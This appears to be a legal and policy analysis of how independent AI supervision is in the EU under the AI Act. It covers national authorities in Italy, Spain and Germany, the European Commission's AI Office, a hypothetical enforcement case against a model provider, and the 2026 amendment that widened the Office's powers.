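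Technical skill is a better argument for Italy's choice of ACN than democratic accountability, since a cybersecurity agency already employs people who can examine software. Liberties' *Monitoring the implementation of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains the constitutional basis for the democratic argument: the prime minister is responsible for the unity of political and administrative direction, and ministers answer for their departments. But the constitution did not force Italy to choose ACN, because Italy has had independent regulators for decades. The law on its communications authority, AGCOM, has guaranteed "full autonomy and independence of judgment and assessment" since 1997.

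### Spain: a new agency under the digital ministry

Spain created a new authority, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), by royal decree in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force. Jaursch mentioned Spain in 2024 as an exception, because member states have almost always had existing bodies enforce EU digital laws.

AESIA is a separate legal person with its own budget and staff, but it belongs to the digital ministry, and its president is the state secretary for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee. On the president's proposal, a governing council appoints and removes the director, who runs the agency day to day. A director who orders a large employer to withdraw its hiring software may therefore depend on a politician whose other job is to help Spanish companies adopt AI. The Court expects prior compliance in this situation.

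AESIA also illustrates how little a separate legal identity does on its own to make an authority independent. The agency is formally further from the ministry than a department would be, but the ministry's second most senior politician for this field holds its top post. Germany's chamber has no legal personality, yet it is much better protected from instructions than AESIA.

Spain was more careful with the sensitive uses. In March 2025 the government approved a preliminary draft of a law on AI governance that divided their supervision among several bodies. The data protection authority, AEPD, was to supervise AI that the security forces use in migration and asylum. The council that governs the judiciary was to supervise AI in the courts, and the central electoral board was to supervise AI that affects elections. AESIA was to supervise most other uses, except in areas with their own supervisors,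 such as banking and insurance.

Spain's plan provides more independence from ministers than Italy's because it keeps a government agency away from judges and elections, where a government has an obvious interest in the outcome. But to satisfy Article 74(8), the judicial council and the electoral board would also have to meet the detailed conditions on staff, money and terms of office. Neither was designed as a technical supervisor, so they would probably need to borrow experts. If those experts came from AESIA, the ministry's agency would regain some influence over the cases.

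### What the stronger wording of the Digital Services Act achieved

The Digital Services Act requires national coordinators to be completely independent. Germany set up its coordinator as an independent unit in the Federal Network Agency, while Italy chose AGCOM and Spain chose its competition regulator, CNMC, both independent authorities. Under the AI Act, which requires less independence, Germany gave most of the work to a part of the same agency that is under ministerial supervision, Italy to ACN and Spain to AESIA. Expertise may explain some of the difference, but the pattern suggests that governments provide about as much independence as the wording of the law requires.

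Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, examined the coordinators in Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy and Romania. Its national member organisations and partners reviewed each country's rules, using a shortened version of the indicators that researchers developed for the Commission in 2011 to assess broadcasting regulators. They looked at legal status, how leaders are chosen, ties to companies, and accountability. All six countries had given the role to an existing authority.

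The results on legal and financial independence varied even though every country was applying the same sentence of EU law.

| Country | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Croatia | Strong | Explicit independence; money mainly from regulatory fees |
| Romania | Strong | Explicit independence; money from its own revenue |
| Bulgaria | Moderate | Explicit independence, but parliament sets the budget every year |
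| Germany | Moderate | Explicit independence, but part of an agency under ministerial supervision |
| Italy | Moderate | Explicit independence and a levy on companies, but no mention of independent authorities in the constitution |
| Czech Republic | Weak | Independence only implied; parliament sets the budget every year |

These ratings are stricter than EU law in some respects. For example, EU law allows parliament to vote on a regulator's budget each year, even for data protection authorities. Fees from companies also have a drawback, because they make the regulator's income depend on the industry it supervises, although a levy set by law gives a single company little leverage. The criticism of Germany is more serious and also applies to the AI chamber. The coordinator and the chamber have strong legal guarantees, but both belong to an agency that ministries supervise in its other work.

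Liberties found insufficient safeguards against political interference in appointments in almost all six countries. In Bulgaria, for example, the government selects the head of the regulator and the prime minister makes the appointment. Most of the countries also had no specific rules for officials who leave to work for the companies they supervised. These gaps probably exist because the Digital Services Act leaves the choice and dismissal of a coordinator's head to the member states. Most countries copied the guarantee that the law spelled out but did little about the parts it left open, and Article 70 of the AI Act spells out even less.

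Strong wording also did not make governments act on time. During 2024 the Commission opened infringement procedures against thirteen states that had not named a coordinator or had not given it the necessary powers, without which independence is of little use. Croatia was one of the thirteen, despite its strong rating.

The study's main limitation is that it mostly assessed rules, not behaviour. The coordinators had been in office for less than a year, so Liberties could not tell whether those with better protection made braver decisions. It also had little data on how much money they received for this task. Similar evidence on AI supervision will not be available soon. The German chamber must submit its first report to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027, but the high-risk rules it was created to enforce do not apply until December 2027.

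## The AI Office as part of the European Commission

The AI Office, which supervises the companies that make the most capable AI models, is a group of Commission officials. The commissioners above them are responsible for the Office's formal decisions. Germany's AI chamber may not take instructions from anyone when it supervises facial recognition by the federal police, but no comparable rule protects the AI Office.

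### What the Commission set up in 2024

The Commission created the Office through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (European Commission, 2024), about six months before the AI Act came into force. The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. It follows the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compare the department to a national ministry and expect the management plan to shape the Office's priorities and resources.

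Much of the Office already existed. CAIDP Europe, in *EU AI Office*, called it a "slight adaptation" of the department's directorate for AI and digital industry. The decision also tasks the Office with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's economic growth. The same officials may therefore both help European AI companies grow and check whether they obey the law.

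The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and references to it in the AI Act "shall be construed as references to the Commission", according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. An article that allows the AI Office to test a model therefore gives that power to the Commission. The Office has no legal personality, so it cannot sue or be sued in its own name, and a company that objects to a decision has to sue the Commission.

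The Act requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission" (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Commission could probably move the Office to another department or replace its head without asking Parliament or the Council. In the Hungarian case, the Court of Justice protected the head of a data protection authority against a reorganisation because he had a six-year term by law, but the head of the AI Office has no protected term.

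Novelli and colleagues conclude that the Office does not issue binding decisions itself but prepares the Commission's. The 2026 amendment, which widened the Office's powers over AI systems, refers to decisions that "the AI Office" adopts. But it left the definition of "AI Office" unchanged, so these are Commission decisions too.

### The independent office that Parliament wanted

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include an AI Office. It provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission. In their joint opinion that year, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board objected that the Commission's dominant role on the new board conflicted with the need for a body free of political influence.

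Parliament went further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, which proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. National supervisory authorities would have held all the votes on its management board. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights would have had non-voting seats. An executive director answering to the board would have run the secretariat.

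The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have been more independent than today's but much weaker. Its main tasks would have been to advise, to coordinate national authorities and to monitor the large models that Parliament called foundation models. It could not have fined their makers, because Parliament left enforcement to the member states. When the legislators reached a deal in December 2023, they kept the name "AI Office" but gave the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models.

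Speed was one reason for placing the AI Office inside the Commission. The Commission adopted its decision less than seven weeks after the political deal on the AI Act, "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could begin before the Act became law. A new agency would have needed its own legal basis, a seat and new staff. The legislators' stated reason, in *Recital 162* of the Act, was to make the best use of centralised expertise and "synergies at Union level". Otherwise, 27 national authorities would have competed for the few people who know how to test the most advanced models.

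Experience with data protection was another argument for central enforcement. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads cross-border cases. For many large technology companies that country is Ireland, and critics have accused the Irish authority of weak enforcement. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that having the Commission impose the fines avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement.

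These are good reasons to supervise models in Brussels, but they do not explain why commissioners should control the supervision. An independent EU agency could also have pooled experts and applied one set of rules to every company. Of the three reasons, only speed clearly favours a Commission department, and it matters less once the Office is running. The Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to other bodies, is a more lasting obstacle to an agency.

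### How a case would proceed

Suppose a company outside the EU releases a new general-purpose model in 2027. Security researchers find that the model helps inexperienced users break into hospital networks, but the company's own assessment rates this risk as low. The company has an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

The Office could discover the problem itself, since it monitors model providers. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects, could send the Office a formal alert. A business that builds hospital software on the model could lodge a complaint. The researchers could also write to the Office, but the Act gives the right to complain about a model provider only to such "downstream" businesses.

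| Step | Who takes the decision | The Board | The scientific panel | The Court of Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | Commission | No vote | Can ask for a request that it needs for its own work | Can review whether the decision is lawful |
| Evaluation of the model | Commission, through the AI Office | The Office must consult it first | Can prompt an evaluation with an alert; its members may do the testing | Can review whether the demand for access is lawful |
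| Measures against the risk | Commission | No vote | No formal role | Can review whether the decision is lawful |
| Fine | Commission | Receives information about fines "as appropriate" | No formal role | Can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

#### The request for information

The Office would normally begin by talking to the company. If that is not enough, the Commission can demand the company's technical documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act caps these fines at 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches by model providers, although Christoph gives the ceiling as 1%.

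The 27 commissioners do not need to meet to approve every request for information. In AKZO Chemie, a 1986 competition case, the Court ruled that the College may authorise one commissioner to order inspections, because an inspection only prepares a later decision. A request for information is a similar preparatory step. In practice, officials would probably draft it, and a senior official or the commissioner for digital policy would approve it.

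That commissioner could also tell the officials to keep talking for another three months. The Act does not prevent this or require anyone to record the reason. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its tasks, but the Commission may refuse.

#### The evaluation

If the documents do not settle the question, the Office can test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the Board first. This is the Board's best opportunity to influence the case, although the Office does not have to follow its advice.

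Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a company's model, including the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot observe the tests.

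The Commission may hire outside experts for the evaluation. It must check whether they are independent of AI companies, for example by looking at their contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if there are serious doubts about the expert's independence. No similar check covers whether experts are independent of the Commission itself, though the Commission must take into account any evaluation work they have already done for it.

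The AI Act forbids members of the scientific panel to seek or take instructions from anyone when they carry out their tasks, so they can tell the Office that a risk is serious even if a commissioner would prefer not to hear it. The officials and commissioners who decide how to respond have no such protection from each other.

#### The measures

If an evaluation of an AI model raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These demands are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces a fine, so in practice they work like orders.

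The company might instead offer to block certain prompts and monitor suspicious users. The Commission can make such commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can also end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments can reduce the danger to hospitals faster than years of litigation. They also give the Commission an easy way to end a politically awkward case, because accepting a weak promise looks much like a successful negotiation. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the Board or the scientific panel before accepting a commitment.

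If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures without waiting for the evaluation. These can include keeping a model off the market. This power is useful, but it also lets a political body make decisions with major economic consequences on incomplete evidence.

#### The fine

The Commission can fine the company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum is €600 million.

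The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can see more, but not the Commission's internal documents. If the trade department had written to the Office that a fine would complicate tariff negotiations, the company would probably not see the letter.

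The Commission normally circulates important drafts internally, so other departments can comment. The College would then decide. In a 1994 case about a plastics cartel, the Court held that the College itself must adopt decisions finding a breach of competition law and may not leave them to one commissioner. The same principle should apply to AI fines. The commissioners for trade, industry and defence would therefore share responsibility for a decision about the safety of a model, and a majority of the College could reject the Office's draft.

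#### What the Court can check

Mishcon's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act. For most decisions, judges check only whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure and applied the law correctly. They tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it made a clear error. For fines, they can also set a different amount.

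The company can therefore challenge a decision it considers too strict. Others would find it much harder to challenge a decision to do nothing. If the Commission closes a case that began with a complaint, it must first let the complainant comment. But the hospitals, the researchers and most of the public would struggle to show that the decision affected them directly and individually, which the EU treaties normally require of private parties.

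Member states and the European Parliament do not have to meet this condition, so either could ask the Court to annul the closing decision. They could also sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would be difficult to show that the Commission had a legal duty to act, because the Act mostly provides that it "may" use its powers. The Court is therefore a much better safeguard against excessive enforcement than against political leniency.

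A delayed investigation can still lead to a fine. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose one, and an information request or a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A new College could therefore revive an investigation that its predecessor neglected, but by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

### Buri's argument about the Digital Services Act

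Ilaria Buri criticised this combination of policymaking and enforcement before the AI Office existed, in *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The article is about the Digital Services Act, which gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the most important duties of very large online platforms. The Act requires national coordinators to be completely independent, but the Commission is a political body with many policies of its own.

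Buri understood why the legislators had centralised enforcement in the Commission. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, had said "there was distrust" among member states about Ireland's ability to regulate the largest technology companies. The Commission also seemed harder for companies to capture than a national regulator. But Buri thought centralisation solved one independence problem but created another, because the Commission might judge a platform in a way that suited its own policies.

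When regulating data transfers to the United States, for example, the Commission wanted to support trade but also had to protect privacy. It twice decided that American protections were adequate, and the Court annulled both decisions, in 2015 and 2020. Buri argued that the Commission could not avoid conflicts of interest if it were also the data protection authority for large platforms.

Another example was the Commission's 2022 proposal to make online services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission also assesses whether platforms do enough against illegal content without harming users' rights. In these assessments, it might be tempted to favour platforms that already scan messages because scanning fits its proposal, even if the legislators had not adopted that proposal.

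These examples show a risk rather than misconduct. The data transfer decisions were policy decisions, and the message-scanning proposal was a draft law. Neither proves that the Commission treated a platform unfairly in an enforcement case, and in 2022 it had not yet begun to enforce the Digital Services Act. A risk would be enough to compromise independence under the Court's data protection judgments, but the AI Act contains no independence rule for the AI Office.

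#### What carries over to AI

The conflict of roles applies to AI too, and in some respects it is stronger. The AI Office has a legal duty to promote AI and must cooperate with EuroHPC, the partnership that runs Europe's public supercomputers. If a European start-up trained its model on one of them and then failed to assess the risk of cyberattacks properly, the Commission might have to restrict a model that it had presented as a success of its policy. The Commission could then have a motive to protect the company, just as the Court feared in 2010 that German governments had.

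The Office also helps companies and experts write codes of practice, which explain how model providers can meet their duties. The Commission later assesses whether each code is adequate and considers companies' commitments under the code when setting fines. If the hospital model's maker followed the code carefully and the risk still went unnoticed, a tough decision could suggest that the code was inadequate. Many regulators have this problem because they write guidance and then enforce it, but an independent regulator would be less likely to have promoted the code as a political achievement.

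The Act's definition of systemic risk from AI models includes effects on fundamental rights, so the Commission may have to decide how much manipulation or discrimination by a model is tolerable. CAIDP Europe regretted that the Office's first public event had included too little discussion of fundamental rights, and asked what role the Commission's justice department would play.

Other parts of Buri's argument apply less well to the AI Office. Platform supervision affects what people may say online, including about the Commission itself, so political control is especially sensitive. Many duties of model providers are narrower. Checking whether a company has published a summary of its training data, for example, leaves the Commission less room for political judgement, so the case for independence is much weaker there. It is strongest where the Office has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

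### Governments' complaints about Commission control

Member states also resisted the Commission's influence, though mainly to protect their own. In its December 2022 position on the AI Act, the Council gave the Board more autonomy and took the chair away from the Commission. Under the final Act, a national representative chairs the Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote but provides the secretariat that prepares the meetings.

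National governments gained control of the AI Board, which, according to researchers cited by Marcelin, only advises and coordinates. The European Data Protection Board, by contrast, can issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. Novelli and colleagues see the AI Board's lack of a similar power as a disadvantage, because it cannot stop one country from interpreting the Act in an unusual way. The AI Board also cannot overrule the Commission's decisions about an AI model.

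Governments have more influence over general procedures than over individual cases. A committee of their representatives had to vote on the implementing regulation before the Commission could adopt it, but governments have no vote on whether the Commission tests the hospital model or fines its maker. A national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this for its own work, but it cannot compel the Commission to act.

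While negotiating the European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators again kept some areas away from the Commission. They left national authorities to supervise AI systems provided by police, border authorities and many financial institutions, even if the provider also developed the underlying model.

A government that objects to the Commission's control may want more power for its own ministries rather than a more independent Office. Giving the Board a vote on individual cases would let 27 governments bargain over them, and a country that hosts a large AI company would have an interest in the result. The Commission's exclusive power at least protects the Office from that kind of pressure.

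### The Commission's case for itself

The best legal defence of the present design is Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the Commission must be "completely independent". The treaties also oblige member states to respect this independence and not to try to influence commissioners in their work, and they bar commissioners from having another job, paid or unpaid. These guarantees are harder to change than those of most national regulators, because every member state would have to ratify an amendment to the treaties.

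The wording resembles the standard for data protection authorities, but it protects AI Office officials only from outsiders, not from the commissioners. Germany made a similar argument in 2010, that its ministries were not an outside influence on data protection authorities, and the Commission opposed it in court and won. It would be awkward for the Commission to rely on that argument now, although the legal situation is different here because no law requires the AI Office to be completely independent.

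A better version of the defence treats the College, not the Office, as the regulator. On this view, the commissioners are like the members of a regulatory authority and the officials are their staff, whom nobody expects to be independent of the people who decide. The comparison works fairly well because the commissioners have a five-year term and may not take instructions. It is weaker in that the College also negotiates trade agreements and hands out research money, among many other responsibilities that a data protection commissioner does not have.

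Another argument in the Commission's favour is democratic control. Parliament approves the Commission before it takes office, can dismiss it as a whole, and can question commissioners about the AI Office's work. This partly answers the democracy objection that Germany raised in 2010. But dismissing the entire Commission is a crude way to correct the handling of a single AI case, and a motion to dismiss it in July 2025 failed by a wide margin. Parliamentary questions are more practical, and an independent authority can answer those too.

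Competition law provides the strongest practical evidence that the College of Commissioners, though a political body, can take decisions that large member states dislike. The Commission has investigated and fined companies for breaking EU competition rules since the 1960s and has often resisted powerful governments. In 2019 it blocked the merger of the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments both supported the deal.

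Competition cases have more safeguards, however. Companies can ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer outside the competition department protects their procedural rights. The Commission must also consult a committee of national competition authorities before it fines a company for a cartel. The implementing regulation for AI models provides for written replies but not for an oral hearing or a hearing officer, and the Board is informed of fines but not consulted on them. Decades of judgments also limit what the Commission can plausibly decide in competition cases, while no comparable judgments exist yet on how much risk an AI model may pose.

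### How the Office performs on the four tests

If a member state built its data protection authority on the same model, officials in the digital ministry would investigate companies and the cabinet would decide the cases. This authority would fail three of the four tests: instructions, appointment and removal, and staff and budget.

Under this design, ministers could instruct the officials and reject their drafts. AI Office officials are in much the same position. EU staff rules forbid them to take instructions from outside their institution but require them to follow orders from within it. An official who considers an order irregular can ask a superior to confirm it in writing, and must obey the confirmed order unless it is manifestly illegal. A written order would leave a record, but few commissioners would need to give one, because officials may engage in the prior compliance that the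 Court fears, for example by not proposing a fine when they know that the College wants to avoid a dispute with a large company.

The imaginary authority would fail on appointment and removal because its head could lose the post at any time, without the protected term that the GDPR requires. The Commission appoints the head of the AI Office and can transfer them to another post. EU staff rules also let the Commission retire senior officials early "in the interests of the service". The commissioners have more protection, but their president can require any of them to resign without proving misconduct.

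The Office's staffing raises the same problem the Court found in Austria's data protection authority. The 2024 decision provides for staffing the Office with officials who already work in DG CNECT or whom the department reassigns "in the light of budgetary constraints". The AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which also promotes the use of AI, funds the Office's operations. Neither the staff nor the budget would be separate enough to meet the independence requirements for a data protection authority.

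The 2026 amendment requires that the AI Office be given "adequate resources", without affecting the normal budget procedure. The legislators also called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. These changes bring the Office closer to the position of the national authorities, which already had such a guarantee. If the Office lacks people who can test the model in the hospital case, the changes may help, but the Commission still decides which officials work on the case.

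The design does best on the review test. Once the College has decided, no other political body can replace its decision, and a company can challenge it in court. A national data protection authority could meet this part of the standard in the same way. But the political intervention that the test is meant to prevent could already have happened when the cabinet discussed the draft.

None of this makes the AI Office unlawful, and an office can gain more independence without leaving the Commission. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is also part of the Commission, but its director-general serves a single seven-year term and may not take instructions on investigations from any government or EU institution. If the Commission threatens that independence, the director-general can take the Commission to the Court of Justice.

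## The 2026 amendment that widened the AI Office's powers

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office much greater powers, but none of the protections that the anti-fraud office OLAF has inside the Commission. The Office has had sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted lets its officials enter a company's premises, order changes to a product and recall it. National authorities with the same powers must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the amendment does not expressly impose this duty on the AI Office.

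### Which systems the Office supervises

The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. The 2024 version already let the Office monitor these systems, but not exclusively. The new article also applies if the system and the model come from different companies in the same "undertaking", a term that EU competition law uses for an economic unit that can include several companies. A model maker therefore cannot avoid the Office's supervision by selling its chatbot through a subsidiary.

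National authorities still supervise four kinds of system, even if the provider also developed the model:

- AI related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic
- AI that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
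- AI for the administration of justice

The condition in the third exception is badly placed. Article 74(6) is about financial supervision, so if the condition also applied to police and border authorities, the exception would never apply to them. The legislators probably meant the condition only for financial institutions.

The fourth exception covers courts but not elections, so the AI Office supervises a company that builds software on its own model to influence how people vote. Article 74(8) requires completely independent supervision of sensitive uses, including such software. The Commission also has a stake in European elections, because the elected Parliament approves the next Commission and can dismiss it.

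The Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. None of the four exceptions applies to these systems. The Commission already supervises these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, and the legislators wanted it to enforce that act and the AI Act coherently. For both groups of systems, the Office's authority covers the provider, and covers users only if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

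### How an investigation works

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, if the systems are intended for this or if the result is foreseeable and reasonable safeguards are missing. If a company's image generator runs on the company's own model and produces such images, a victim can complain directly to the AI Office, which is not possible in a case about a model.

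The Office can request information informally or by a binding decision. A company may decline an informal request, but if it answers, it must not mislead the Office. The Office can also order access to the system and require the company to preserve data. To test the product, the Office can obtain it under a cover identity.

Articles 75a to 75d set out the rest of the procedure. During an inspection, officials can copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it is, but may not demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

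As in a case about a model, the company receives preliminary findings before the Office decides, and normally has at least ten working days to respond. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking one of the Act's bans and 3% for most other breaches. The Office can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

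The Office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding a breach. It must reject commitments that would not ensure compliance, and give its reasons. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the facts change.

#### What the public would see

The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, fines and commitments, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. If it opens an investigation and finds no grounds for action, it must close the case by a decision and publish that decision too. A commissioner therefore could not end an awkward investigation without a published decision.

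But the Office can use its powers before it formally opens an investigation. It could request documents, test the image generator, conclude that the problem is serious and then do nothing more. It would not have to publish anything, because there would be no decision to publish. Under the amendment, the Office also "may" open an investigation but does not have to.

Even in a formal case, some of the Office's contacts with governments would stay hidden, because the company's right to see the file does not cover the Office's correspondence with national authorities. If a ministry wrote to ask for a light fine, neither the company nor the public would see the letter.

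### What a national authority can do

A national authority that suspects the image generator's maker of a breach can't investigate on its own, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it acts, it must report major developments.

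Countries that have not named a contact point cannot use this procedure. Article 75a separately lets an authority ask the Office to assess a case on a lower threshold of suspicion, but sets no deadline for a reply.

In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks on a February draft, the Netherlands warned that national authorities would be unable to intervene if the Office chose not to. Parliament's negotiating position included a partial remedy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. If the Commission had not opened proceedings against a very large platform or search engine, the authority in the country of its main establishment would have been allowed to act. Ireland wanted to go further and let the Office act only if the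 national authority had not.

The final text contains neither rule. A national fallback would have limited the damage from political leniency in Brussels, because a second authority could have taken the case. However, for many large platforms that authority would have been Irish, and other member states distrusted Irish enforcement. The four-month duty is a weaker safeguard because it only requires the Office to explain its inaction to a national authority. The Office need not publish the explanation, and the authority cannot take over the case.

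National authorities have a smaller role in other decisions. The Office must notify them before it restricts or recalls a system on their market, but they cannot veto the decision.

### Money

Article 64(3) guarantees the AI Office adequate resources but sets no minimum and creates no separate budget. Parliament and the Council can still approve less than the Office needs, and the preamble leaves it to the Commission to allocate the money and staff.

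In its November 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It argued that member states would save money because they would no longer have to supervise these systems.

The Office can recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules, though the amendment does not specify whether it keeps this money. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office has no direct financial reason to impose large ones.

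### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission presented centralisation as a simplification. It pointed to delays in naming national authorities and wanted one office to oversee a large number of systems. The final preamble adds that supervision should be more coherent and effective. This argument is reasonable when one company makes both the model and the product. If the image generator's safeguards fail, the cause may lie in the model, and two supervisors would need to examine much of the same evidence.

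The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This reasoning is hard to accept for a transfer of powers from national authorities to the Commission itself. Shared supervision was an obvious alternative, and Estonia later proposed limiting the Office to cross-border cases. Sweden objected that some of the changes would normally require a careful assessment.

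#### Joint Opinion 1/2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded on 20 January 2026. In a press release on their Joint Opinion 1/2026, they supported the aim of simpler rules but asked for the law's operative part to define the AI Office's role clearly. They also wanted to prevent overlap between the Office's role and the EDPS's independent supervision of AI in EU institutions. Pingen (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, also reports their call to define the limits of the Office's exclusive competence.

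They got most of what they wanted. Article 75(1) lists the exceptions. The preamble confirms that the European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for EU institutions, but Article 75(1) does not. A preamble guides interpretation but does not create a binding exception, so the Supervisor has to rely on the older rule in Article 74(9), which the amendment left in place.

#### Governments and Parliament

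Germany supported central supervision of AI on very large platforms. It also wanted the Office to oversee systems from companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, unless EU product law covers those systems. But it was sceptical of centralising supervision further, particularly where the Office would displace established supervisors, such as financial regulators. It complained that who supervised a system would depend on who had developed the model instead of how risky the system was. It also expected more systems to move to the Office as more companies learned to build their own models. Poland feared a similar shift if a few large model makers came to dominate the market.

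These governments were also defending their own authorities' powers, so their objections are not necessarily arguments for independence. Austria came closest to making that argument when it said national authorities should keep oversight of the sensitive uses in Article 74(8) because the AI Office "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions".

Electron Libre's *AI Act Omnibus* described doubts in Parliament about centralising supervision in the AI Office, and even resistance to it. But Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* found that Parliament's first draft report made only minor changes to the proposal. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It accepted the Office's wider role but added the fallback for national authorities. In June it approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according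 to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules, so the abstentions are poor evidence of doubts about the AI Office.

The main changes relevant to independence were these:

| Subject | Earlier text or request | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Office's enforcement powers | Proposal: the Commission defines them in an implementing act | Articles 75a to 75d define them |
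| Exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model | February draft: products and critical infrastructure | Also some systems in policing, border control, finance and justice |
| Tests of high-risk systems before sale | February draft: the Commission may delegate them to outside testing bodies | The Commission must delegate them |
| Platforms, if the Commission does not act | Parliament: a national authority may act | No national fallback |
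| Policy aims in enforcement | Parliament: the Office should promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights | No such clause |

The first change is probably the most important. Under the proposal, the Commission would have written the rules for its own inspections and fines, although a committee of national representatives might have had a vote. The Commission can now settle only details, such as access to files and limitation periods.

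The change on testing addresses part of an objection from Spain, which warned that the Commission would lose independence if it both approved systems before sale and supervised them afterwards. Outside bodies now do the tests, but they act on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the work if they do it badly.

### Does the Office have a duty of independence?

Article 11(2) of the 2019 regulation on market surveillance imposes the same duty of independence on market surveillance authorities as Article 70 of the AI Act does. The amendment refers to several other articles of the 2019 regulation, including those on powers, costs, confidentiality and the right to be heard, but not to Article 11(2).

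The best argument for applying the duty anyway is recital 33 of the amendment, which gives the AI Office the "same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority, and all the "powers and responsibilities" of one. Those responsibilities include acting independently. It would also be odd if the Office could search a company's premises as a market surveillance authority without having the duties that normally come with that power.

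However, Article 75a itself transfers only "powers", and a recital cannot add a duty that the article leaves out. The 2019 regulation also addresses authorities that member states designate, and the AI Office is not one of them. The legislators were more explicit about regulatory sandboxes. The amendment lets the Office run one and provides that references to national authorities in the sandbox chapter also mean the Office. It contains no such provision for Article 70, which is in another chapter.

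During drafting, Austria proposed a sentence applying Article 70's requirements to the AI Office, which would have given it the same duties of independence and impartiality as national authorities, and the same guarantee of resources. The final text guarantees resources but includes no duty of independence. It is unclear why the legislators left this duty out when Austria's proposal offered a simple way to include it.

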